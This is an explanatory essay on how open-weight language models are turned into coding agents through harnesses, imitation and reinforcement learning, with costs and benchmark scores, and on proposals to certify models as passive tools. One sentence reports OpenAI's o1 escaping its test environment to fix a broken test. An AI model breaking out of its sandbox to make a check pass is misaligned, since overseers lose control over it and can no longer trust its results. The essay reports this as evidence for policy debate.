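# Turning open-weight language models into agents by further training, and what it means for rules that certify models as tools

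## What turns a language model into an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. By itself it cannot open a file or run a program, and it stops when it reaches the end of its answer. An AI agent is a larger system with a language model inside it. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as the degree to which a system pursues long-range goals by acting directly in the world, with little human intervention. The paper does not count the language models of its day as agents, but it notes that the right surrounding software could make such a model more agentic.

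The difference matters to anyone who wants to regulate agents more strictly than chatbots. An authority could test a model at release and certify it as a tool, meaning it answers when asked but cannot reliably carry out long tasks by itself. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer controls what happens to it afterwards. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the weights), run them and change them. Chan and colleagues warned that tests before deployment miss what people do later, when they train a model further or connect it to outside tools. How useful a certificate is therefore depends on how much work it takes to turn a tool into an agent.

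Developers build these models in stages. Training on a large body of text yields a base model, which predicts how a text continues. Further training turns the base model into an instruction model, which answers requests in conversation. Many developers now add training on agent work. In papers on agents, "base model" often means whatever model the researchers started from, usually an instruction model, which causes confusion.

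### One task from start to finish

Most of the evidence comes from software repair, where tests can check whether an agent succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a real task from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. A human programmer fixed this with two lines of code that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

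For a language model to make that repair, it needs a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), the software that connects the model to a computer. In a typical run, the harness might start by sending the model the text of the complaint, a list of tools and the format for calling them. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as a command that searches the code for the word "authenticate". The model only writes the command. The harness extracts it from the reply, runs it in an isolated copy of the project, and adds the output to the conversation as an observation. The model then receives the whole conversation and writes its next action, perhaps to open the file with the login function. Next it writes an edit that inserts the two lines, and a short script to check that the query no longer happens. When the model issues a "submit" action, the harness gathers the changed lines into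 a patch, which counts only if it passes tests that the model never saw. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a coding agent cheaply, calls the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations a trajectory.

The software for this can be simple. The harness mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, the command line. Larger harnesses such as OpenHands, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code add separate tools for reading and editing files, and some of them shorten the conversation automatically when it grows too long.

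The hard part is keeping the loop going over many turns. The successful trajectories collected in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) averaged 19 turns. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 83.7 turns per attempt for a small open model. If a model had a 2% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake on each turn, it would get through 80 turns only about one time in five. A model that gives good answers in conversation can therefore still be a poor agent.

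### How ordinary models fail

The most basic way a language model fails as an agent is by getting the format wrong. Shen and colleagues observe that a model that cannot reliably produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent, whatever else it can do. Base models have this problem in an extreme form because they continue the text they are given, and the natural continuation of a bug report is often more of the report rather than a tool call.

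Instruction models do better, but by less than one might expect. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of repair tasks and used GPT-5 to sort several models' failed runs by cause. Qwen3-32B, an open instruction model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 3.4% of the tasks. It submitted nothing in 52.7% of its failed runs, and GPT-5 attributed 78.8% of those to misuse of the tools and 19.8% to the model getting stuck in a loop. Nearly half of the wrong patches it did submit contained a syntax error. Stronger models also have trouble with tools. GPT-5 submitted nothing in 72.8% of its own failed runs, mostly because of tool misuse. The researchers cut off every run at 50 turns or two dollars.

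Other models lose track of the task. *ISO-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can speed up the software that serves language models, gives examples. MiniMax-M2.1 wrote optimization plans for 75 steps without making a tool call. GPT-OSS-120B began writing imitations of the standard libraries that the project depends on. GLM-4.7 made 59 successful edits, ran into a confusing error message, and then cycled through version-control commands until it hit the 400-step limit without declaring the task finished.

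Some runs stop too early, partly because of the harness. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models through three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. In the Goose harness, Qwen 3.6 Plus had 20 failures in which the agent gave up when stuck. In OpenHands it had only three, but it more often submitted plausible wrong answers or ran out of turns.

Finally, an agent is limited by its model's context window, the most text that the model can take in at once. Coding trajectories often need 32,000 tokens or more, according to Shen and colleagues, and a model with a short window loses track of the task or stops. In a test by Deng and colleagues, even Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model of 2025, ran out of context in 57.4% of the failed runs that it did not submit. Software can help a little. In an experiment described in *Harness or Model?* (2026), shortening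 old tool output roughly doubled the share of failing tests that an agent repaired under a tight window, but made almost no difference under a wide one.

In stronger models, poor judgment replaces mechanical errors as the main cause of failure. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that in 64% to 69% of the failures of five capable models, the agent edited the right functions but got the fix wrong. Weaker models failed earlier, before reaching the relevant code. Further training would probably cure loops and malformed commands more easily than bad programming.

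### Three routes to agency

The cheapest way to turn a language model into an agent is to leave its weights unchanged and run it in a harness with suitable instructions. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran the unmodified Qwen3-32B in four harnesses on real repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It solved 29.0% in OpenHands, 23.2% in Claude Code, 18.4% in OpenCode and 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Free software alone therefore turned this instruction model into an agent, though a poor one. Whether a model that solves 29% of these tasks is still "tool-like" depends on the threshold a regulator sets.

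Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher attempts many tasks, and the trainer usually keeps only the attempts that passed the tests. Training then adjusts the weaker model's weights so that, given the conversation up to each point, it assigns a higher probability to the tokens the teacher wrote next. The trainer may adjust every weight or, with low-rank adaptation, only a small set of added ones. Pan and colleagues used 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to train a 32-billion-parameter instruction model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Before training, the model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of the tasks, and training reduced that share. Shen and colleagues note that, in imitation, the teacher's ability largely caps the weaker model's, with modest exceptions.

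Reinforcement learning trains a model without a teacher. The model attempts tasks in working software environments, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. In principle, the model can improve beyond any existing teacher. But Shen and colleagues point out that a model that starts too weak improves slowly or not at all, because it produces almost nothing worth reinforcing. They also describe the method as unstable and say it requires a lot of infrastructure.

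Hou and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning using the same starting models and 3,200 training tasks, and averaged each result over three runs. The older model, Qwen3-8B, had first received a little training in the harness's tool-call format, while Qwen3.5-9B started as its developer had released it. The figures are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
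|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting point | 11.2 | 53.2 |
| Imitation | 21.5 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.9 | 58.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 59.9 |

Imitation raised the older, weaker model's score about twice as much as reinforcement learning did. For the newer, stronger model, the two gains were equal within the noise. The first row may be the most important. Before any of this training, the newer model already scored more than twice as high as the older one did after it, even though the two are nearly the same size.

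### Learning from groups of attempts

The usual form of reinforcement learning for this work is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. Earlier practice required a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO replaces that estimate with a simple comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and training judges each attempt against the others. The score that results is the attempt's advantage, A:

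A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one repair and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the group mean is 2/8, or 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards as √(k(G − k))/G for k successes in G attempts. Here that is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful trajectories and lowers it for those in the other six, with limits on how far any single update can go. Rarer successes have larger advantages. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would be about +2.65.

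The same number applies to every token the model wrote in a trajectory. An unhelpful step in a successful run is therefore reinforced as strongly as the edit that fixed the bug, and it takes many groups for such errors to average out.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is their mean. The numerator is then zero for each attempt, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed, but that is less of a worry.

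Bay and Yearick give the chance that a group is silent, meaning its attempts all succeed or all fail, as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, about 10% of groups are silent when p is 25%, about 66% when p is 5%, and about 92% when p is 1%. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes an agent training run in which about 40% of the training batch provided no signal.

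This is why trainers often begin with imitation, which makes the model good enough that some attempts succeed. Hou and colleagues tried a different remedy. When every attempt in a group failed, a stronger model took over one of them partway through, played a limited number of turns, and handed control back. If the weaker model then completed the task, they trained it to imitate the stronger model's turns. This brought Qwen3-8B to 25.7%, slightly above imitation followed by reinforcement learning. A weak starting model makes it harder to learn by trial and error, but less so for developers who have access to a stronger model.

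### Reading the scores

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem has a written report of the issue and hidden tests, some to check the repair and others to check that nothing else broke. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers screen a larger set, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Researchers who train smaller models still use the benchmark heavily, mainly because they can compare their results with many earlier ones.

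Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work through the command line, including system administration, security, data science and model training. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a worked solution that shows the task is possible. The benchmark also includes a reference harness, Terminus 2, so researchers can test different models under the same conditions.

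Few researchers test under the same conditions, and the harness can change a score considerably. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and at 63.2% in a fuller harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) checked how much of such gaps is real by running seven models through three harnesses and then repeating runs with nothing changed. On the larger of their two sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks, they could establish that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points, and they cite earlier work in which scores from identical runs differed by up to 6 points. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. They also cite a harness that scored 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how thoroughly it was connected to the benchmark.

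Models that learned agency by imitation are much more sensitive to the harness. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on trajectories from OpenHands. Its developers had reported a score of 52.6% in OpenHands, but it scored 8.4% in OpenCode, less than half the unmodified model's score there, because OpenCode could not parse its tool calls. *CoTrace* (2026) found a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where gains from training largely vanished under an unfamiliar harness. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, and the spread does widen after training. But the unmodified Qwen3-32B was already sensitive to the harness, losing more than two-thirds of its score between its best harness and its worst.

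A before-and-after comparison within one paper, in one harness, is therefore fairly good evidence of what training did, but a gap of a few points between two papers is very weak evidence. An official who tested that fine-tuned model in OpenCode would have seen a score of 8.4% and might well have classified it as a tool.

### The missing test subject

Most leading open models of 2026 have already been trained on agent work. Researchers therefore can't use them to test how far that training would take a model that is still only a tool, and nobody could plausibly certify them as tools in the first place. Liu and Han tested several of them as released. On SWE-bench Verified tasks outside the hardest bands, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 67% to 72% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 81% to 84%, depending on the harness and the run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) likewise runs the open models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling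 as agents in three different harnesses, with no further training.

Researchers have to infer what it takes to turn a certified tool into an agent from experiments on substitute models, and each kind of substitute is misleading in its own way. Older instruction models such as Qwen2.5-Coder knew less about programming than a tool-like model of 2026 presumably would, so their modest scores after training probably understate what someone could achieve today. Small models have the same weakness, and they also cost less to train, which makes the work look easier than it would be at full size. Newer instruction models may have had some practice with tools before outside researchers trained them, in which case they need less further training than a certified tool would. A recent base model is the closest substitute, but it lacks the ability to follow instructions, which a certified tool would already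 have.

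## The case for and against certifying models as tools

An official who certifies a model as a tool might be vouching for any of three things. With a system certificate, the official vouches that one finished product, made up of a model and a specific harness, instructions and tools, cannot reliably carry out long tasks by itself. A weights certificate extends that claim to the released parameters in any harness. A reach certificate extends it to everything a person could make from those parameters within stated limits on money, computing, data and skill.

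Let S(w, h) be the share of long tasks that a model with weights w completes in harness h. Let τ be the share at which a regulator stops calling a model a tool, and let B be the budget.

- System certificate: S(w, h₀) < τ in the one harness h₀ that the official examined.
- Weights certificate: S(w, h) < τ in every available harness h.
- Reach certificate: S(w′, h) < τ in every available harness h, for all weights w′ that someone can make from w at a cost of B or less.

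Suppose the threshold τ is 10% on SWE-bench Verified. In the tests by Thangarajah and colleagues, the unmodified Qwen3-32B solved 8.0% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 29.0% in OpenHands. It would therefore qualify for a system certificate in mini-SWE-agent, but not for a weights certificate. The Qwen2.5-Coder model that Pan and colleagues trained started at 7.0% and reached 20.6% after training on 491 trajectories. Even if no harness could have raised the original score above 10%, a reach certificate would have been wrong for any budget that covered that training.

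A reach certificate can also go out of date, even if nobody changes the model. As computing gets cheaper and people publish better training data, the same budget buys a better agent.

### Lighter rules for passive models

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) makes a detailed proposal for treating tools more leniently. A physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, he argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because those systems could replace people wholesale. A system that lacks one of the three is easier to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a highly capable model that only answers questions is general but passive. He expects such tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, and he wants the law to make them the easier choice for companies.

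He relies mainly on liability. Building or running a system that combines all three properties would count as abnormally dangerous, a category in which the law already holds people responsible for harm without proof of fault. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives would be held personally responsible for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by satisfying an agency or an accredited auditor that the system is weak (below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow, passive or guaranteed safe. "Passive" means that the system has very little ability to act or do complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". Because it also covers what the system could do after modification, this is a reach certificate.

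Developers could also avoid strict liability by limiting computation, even if their model were an excellent agent. A model qualifies for this exemption if its training and operation use at most a tenth of the computation that Aguirre's caps allow, which for training means no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. His accounting rules partly close this loophole, since a model trained on another model's output must count the computation used to train that other model. A small model that imitates a leading commercial one might therefore exceed the limit, though the person training it would often have no way of knowing how much computation went into training the commercial model.

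Aguirre also drafts licensing tiers:

| Tier | Model | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, with a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
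| RT-4 | Above a computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system counts as strong in autonomy if it performs many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". A general model with expert-level ability falls in RT-3 if it is strong in autonomy and in RT-2 if it is not. RT-2 still requires audits and a safety case, but RT-3 requires a permanent shutdown switch, which no developer can promise for weights that strangers run on their own computers. The finding on autonomy would therefore probably determine whether a developer could release a strong open-weight model at all.

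Aguirre allows no exemption for open weights and tells assessors to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can. He concedes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests two remedies, "myopic" models with weakened planning ability and "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Developers would presumably train these limits into the model, so under his rule about guardrails, assessors would have to ask whether someone else could train them out.

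Aguirre's examples show how hard the test is to apply. He lists GPT-4 as a model without strong autonomy, yet Pan and colleagues had already used GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, as a software agent whose work other models could imitate. He leaves industry consortia, working with governments and non-profit groups, to define the test's terms, including "modest" and "easily", which could be read very broadly until then.

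### A model without goals

Other researchers are trying to design a model that is passive from the start. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one such system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it.

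Their design removes goal-directedness and leaves the system as few ways to act as possible. One part, the world model, generates theories that explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. It keeps no memory between queries.

The researchers also explain how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A program could ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, take that action, add the result to the next query, and repeat. To guard against misuse, the researchers would have a second copy of the system estimate the harm from each answer and block the risky ones. That might work on a company's servers, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could run the model without the second copy.

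Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their design, the model, called the Predictor, only estimates probabilities. Any agency comes from the software around it, which must choose among outputs by explicit, audited rules. Training may not reward the Predictor for what happens when people act on its predictions, which excludes reinforcement learning toward real-world outcomes, a standard way to make an agent. The training data also label ordinary text as claims that somebody made, so that the Predictor learns to explain human goals without adopting them.

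Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its safety filter:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The bound comes from grouping all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

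They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Nobody can compute R or C directly. Testers can disprove a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none does not confirm it.

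Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal requirement on training is hard to check from a model's outward behavior, so a certifier would need evidence of how the developer trained the model. Aguirre describes computer chips that could supply cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing used in a training run. Such proof could support a certificate about a model's history, but not about what someone might later do with the weights. The theorem doesn't cover later use either, because it concerns harm that originates in the Predictor itself. The researchers exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

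### Grading agency

A regulator might prefer to rate a model's agency on a scale rather than make a yes-or-no finding. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency by scoring three traits: how rigidly the system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. For each trait, researchers would train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the trait from the numbers the model computes internally as it runs.

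A second probe would supply a direction v in which to change those numbers, turning the measurement into an "agency slider". While the model runs, software would replace its internal state h with h + αv and adjust α until the measurement reaches the chosen level. Regulators could then cap agency by industry, and insurers could charge more for higher settings.

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments of their own and say that the approach needs empirical validation. They rely on earlier work in which probes detected and altered a chatbot's internal representation of user traits such as age and education. Even if the sliders worked, they would support only a system certificate, because software has to apply them on every run and anyone who downloads the model can skip that software. Further training might also change the model's internal activity enough that the old probes misread it.

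*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. From least to most autonomous, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An observer can only watch and press an emergency stop. To get an "autonomy certificate", a developer submits a working agent and evidence of how it behaves to an independent body. If the body's own tests confirm the evidence, it certifies the highest level at which the agent can operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. Changing any of these can void the certificate, in which case the developer has to apply again.

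This certificate explicitly covers a system, which suits a commercial product whose maker controls the updates. But with open weights, anyone who downloads the model can build a new system that nobody has examined.

The proposed test has another weakness for this purpose. Evaluators first run the agent without help, then add help until it passes, and grade it by how much it needed. A skilled agent instructed to ask before every step could get the same low grade as one too inept to work alone. Deleting a line from the prompt might make the skilled agent fully autonomous, whereas the inept one would need training, so a regulator worried about open weights needs to know why an agent got a low grade.

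### Why tools might not stay tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building it as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. On his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve a goal, but the tool shows the answer to a person, while the agent carries it out.

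If that last step is the only difference, a few lines of software can turn a tool into an agent. One reply is that tools and agents also differ earlier, in how they choose their answers. In the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a participant considered a medical system that eliminates a disease by writing a report so terrifying that the patient dies. The participant thought this system was still agent-like because it chose its words for their effect on the reader. A proper tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding a model for the consequences of its predictions serves much the same purpose. The rule does make a model safer, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants an agent and builds the loop.

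Many people will want agents. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents that act for themselves and learn by reinforcement. The economic prediction has held up well, since developers now train most leading open models on agent work. The claim about intelligence is weaker, because language models learned much of what they know by predicting fixed text, without acting on anything. This shouldn't reassure certifiers, though, because if prediction alone supplies most of a model's ability, a passive model already has most of what an agent needs.

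The premise that a good predictor needs only a loop to act becomes more accurate as models improve. Karnofsky's imagined tool could already calculate the best action, so it would need only the loop. The unmodified Qwen3-32B was a much weaker predictor and was a poor agent when run in a loop. If the risk of a fatal mistake per turn in the earlier example fell from 2% to 0.1%, the model would get through 80 turns 92% of the time.

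That is awkward for Scientist AI, which its designers want to make as accurate as possible. Restricting its output to probabilities would not help much. An ordinary language model could propose ten commands, Scientist AI could estimate how likely each was to lead to a working repair, and a harness could run the one rated most likely to succeed.

Stuart Armstrong makes a weaker argument in *Tools want to become agents*. He observes that a tool asked for the best plan should consider every resource its owner has, including the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. But a person still has to accept that plan, and people have been turning language models into agents without such advice.

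*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers intend. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve hard problems, so the episode is some evidence about that kind of training but little evidence about a model that has only learned to predict text.

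### Replies from the defenders

A certificate could be useful even if the model can be turned into an agent, provided that doing so costs enough to deter most people who might misuse it. But with open weights, once one group has paid for the conversion and published the result, anyone can download the agent. The budget in a reach certificate should therefore be based on what the best-funded group willing to publish might spend, which is much more than a typical user would.

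A defender of certification can answer that anyone who publishes a popular model is fairly easy to find, and that whoever modified it can be held liable. Liability should work against companies with assets and a reputation, but it would do little against anonymous developers or people in countries that ignore the rules. A later section covers how existing law treats modified models.

Certification also leaves open whether the original developer is liable for agents that others make from its model. If the developer shares liability for all of them, a tool certificate offers little protection, and few companies will rely on one to release weights. But a developer whose responsibility ends with the certificate has little reason to care how easily others can convert the model. A compromise would hold the developer responsible for agents that others could have made within the certified budget,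 and only the modifier responsible for anything more expensive. Courts would then need a credible estimate of what the conversion should have cost.

The defenders' best reply is that a passive model may lack skills that a harness cannot supply, such as issuing valid commands for dozens of turns, noticing that a repair has failed and knowing when to stop. If these skills take a lot of training data and expert work to instill, a certificate based on their absence has some value. Qwen2.5-Coder's improvement gives evidence for both sides, because some of what the model lacked was easy to add, but it still failed most of the tasks after training.

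Certification might also make the eventual agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that increasingly capable tools build up planning ability that agents can later use. Rules that favor tools would encourage companies to release stronger passive models, so anyone who converted one would get a more capable agent. The essay considers whether researchers should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools. That conclusion follows only if people will build dangerous agents regardless of the law, and regulation might at least delay them. Even if the delay is worthwhile, stronger tools would still make the eventual agents more capable.

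### What argument cannot settle

Much of this dispute depends on how much it costs to turn a model into an agent. "Modest modification" could mean a new prompt, a 100-line harness, a fine-tuning run on a few hundred trajectories or months of reinforcement learning by a specialist team. The same model could count as passive under the narrower readings and as an agent under the broader ones. Reasoning about the nature of agency can't establish how much each step costs or how much it improves a particular model.

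It also cannot establish whether conversion takes less training as passive models improve. A more knowledgeable model might need only a few examples of how to use its tools. Or long tasks might depend on habits that ordinary text rarely teaches, so that even a model that answers questions very well would need extensive practice. Aguirre's remark that the three properties tend to rise together fits the first possibility, while his hope for powerful oracles depends on something like the second. Hou and colleagues' comparison of an older and a newer model does not settle this, because the newer one may already have been trained on agent tasks.

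## Reports of training agents by imitation

People have trained agents by imitation since at least 2023, when two projects, AgentTuning and FireAct, fine-tuned language models on the trajectories of stronger ones in tasks such as searching the web for an answer or shopping on a mock website. Pan and colleagues cite both as evidence that a stronger model's trajectories improve a weaker model. Their 2024 project, SWE-Gym, applied the method to software repair, where training tasks were scarce. Building 2,438 tasks with working tests from 11 software projects took about 200 hours of human work and six terabytes of storage. The team then had the resources to collect only 491 successful trajectories, and Qwen2.5-Coder's score on SWE-bench Verified was still rising with each addition to the data.

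Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made tasks much cheaper to create by reversing the procedure. They used language models and simple scripts to insert bugs into 128 working Python projects, rather than finding real bugs and rebuilding the projects around them. They kept each bug that made at least one test fail, which yielded about 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and 20 hours of one person's time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, then made 17,906 attempts at some of the tasks, at a cost not included in the $1,360, and succeeded 6,457 times. The researchers kept at most three trajectories per task, because too many easy ones made the trained model worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 33.4 points, to 40.2%.

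### SERA: imitation without tests

Both projects used tests to choose which trajectories to imitate. Shen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found they could do without tests. Their method, which produced the SERA models, has the teacher attempt each task twice.

The first attempt begins with a function chosen at random from one of 121 codebases. A deliberately vague prompt tells the teacher that there is a problem of a certain type, drawn from a list of 51, somewhere around that function. There may be no real bug, so the teacher often tidies or restructures the code instead. This produces a trajectory and a patch, P₁. The teacher then writes a pull request description, the note programmers attach to a proposed edit. In the second attempt, the teacher sees only this note and the original code, and tries to make the same change. This produces a second trajectory and patch, P₂.

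A formula called line-level recall compares the two patches:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

The value r is the fraction of changed lines in the first patch that also appear in the second. If the first patch changed eight lines and the second reproduced six, r would be 0.75. The researchers call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1 and soft-verified if r is between 0 and 1.

With up to 7,400 trajectories, models trained only on perfect matches scored about the same as models trained on unfiltered data. The difference was close to statistically significant (p = 0.066, with three runs per condition), so a small effect is possible. Shen and colleagues suggest that even failed attempts teach a model to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. They expect correctness to matter more once a model has learned those skills.

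The trained model's score depended heavily on the teacher's reasoning. Training on 4,200 full trajectories gave a score of 41.0%. Training on the same trajectories with the reasoning deleted, leaving only the tool calls, gave 23.0%, slightly below the 24.4% reported for Qwen3-32B without this training.

For their best model, they trained Qwen3-32B on 25,224 unfiltered second attempts by GLM-4.6, a much larger open-weight model. The trained model solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000.

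### What SERA cost

Shen and colleagues trained the same starting model on increasing amounts of data from a smaller teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. The costs below cover generating the data and training the model, at $2 an hour for each H100 graphics processor.

| Trajectories | Score (%) | Cost with teacher on rented processors | Cost with teacher through a paid service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5 | $75 | $37 |
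| 1,500 | 38.9 | $280 | $138 |
| 7,400 | 44.0 | $1,382 | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6 | $2,987 | $1,469 |

The score rose by about nine points with the first $75 of spending and by another thirteen with the next $2,900. The researchers fitted the curve y = c − a·x⁻ᵇ to these results, where y is the score, x is the cost and c is the ceiling that the score approaches as spending grows. The fitted ceiling is about 70%, but that is far beyond anything they measured.

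The paper's headline price of $2,000, or 40 days of work for one processor, is for surpassing DeepSWE, an earlier open agent that scored 42.2%, not for training the 49.5% model. At the paper's rate of $0.17 per GLM-4.6 trajectory, the data and training for the 49.5% model come to about $4,300. That may be too low, because the rate comes from token counts for single attempts, and each trajectory in this dataset required two. Counting both attempts gives roughly $7,200, which a determined hobbyist could still afford.

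The paper also describes SERA as 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning and 57 times cheaper than earlier synthetic data. The first figure compares it with SkyRL-Agent, which used reinforcement learning on the same starting model and reached 39.4% for $9,202. SERA's fitted curve reaches 39.4% at $352, which gives the ratio of 26. The cheapest run that actually reached that score cost $560, which would give a ratio of about 16.

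The figure of 57 is much less reliable. Shen and colleagues estimate that SWE-smith's data took $3,395 to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 32.6%, and their curve for SERA reaches the same score at $60. But no SERA run cost that little, and SERA started from the newer Qwen3-32B, which needed only another eight points. In a fairer test, with the same starting model, the same teacher and 4,776 trajectories each, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. SERA's data was clearly better, but this result alone doesn't establish a factor of 57. On the other hand, the $3,395 appears to understate SWE-smith's cost, because it covers one attempt per trajectory, whereas Yang and colleagues' teacher needed nearly three attempts for each success.

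Training an agent for a single codebase is cheaper. A model trained on 8,000 trajectories from the Django project, at a cost of about $1,300, solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, compared with 51.2% for its teacher and 45.6% for a model trained on 10,000 general trajectories. It also scored slightly higher than the teacher on a second project, but lower on a third. Its leads over the teacher are small enough to be due to chance, and the teacher scored higher on all three projects when both models had a longer context window. Even so, training an agent for one well-defined setting can apparently bring it close to its teacher's level at a similar cost.

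### Larger datasets

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) reports results from a larger budget. The company had Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight agent, attempt 51,201 tasks several times each, and kept the 155,144 trajectories that passed the tests. After training on these trajectories, Qwen3-32B reached 59.4% and a model with only 4 billion parameters reached 43.0%.

Generating the data cost $130,000. Based on the company's prices and token counts, about $102,000 of this was spent on text the teacher had already processed, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. Long tasks are therefore expensive to record even when the teacher writes very little. The total excludes training, which the company did on 64 H100s.

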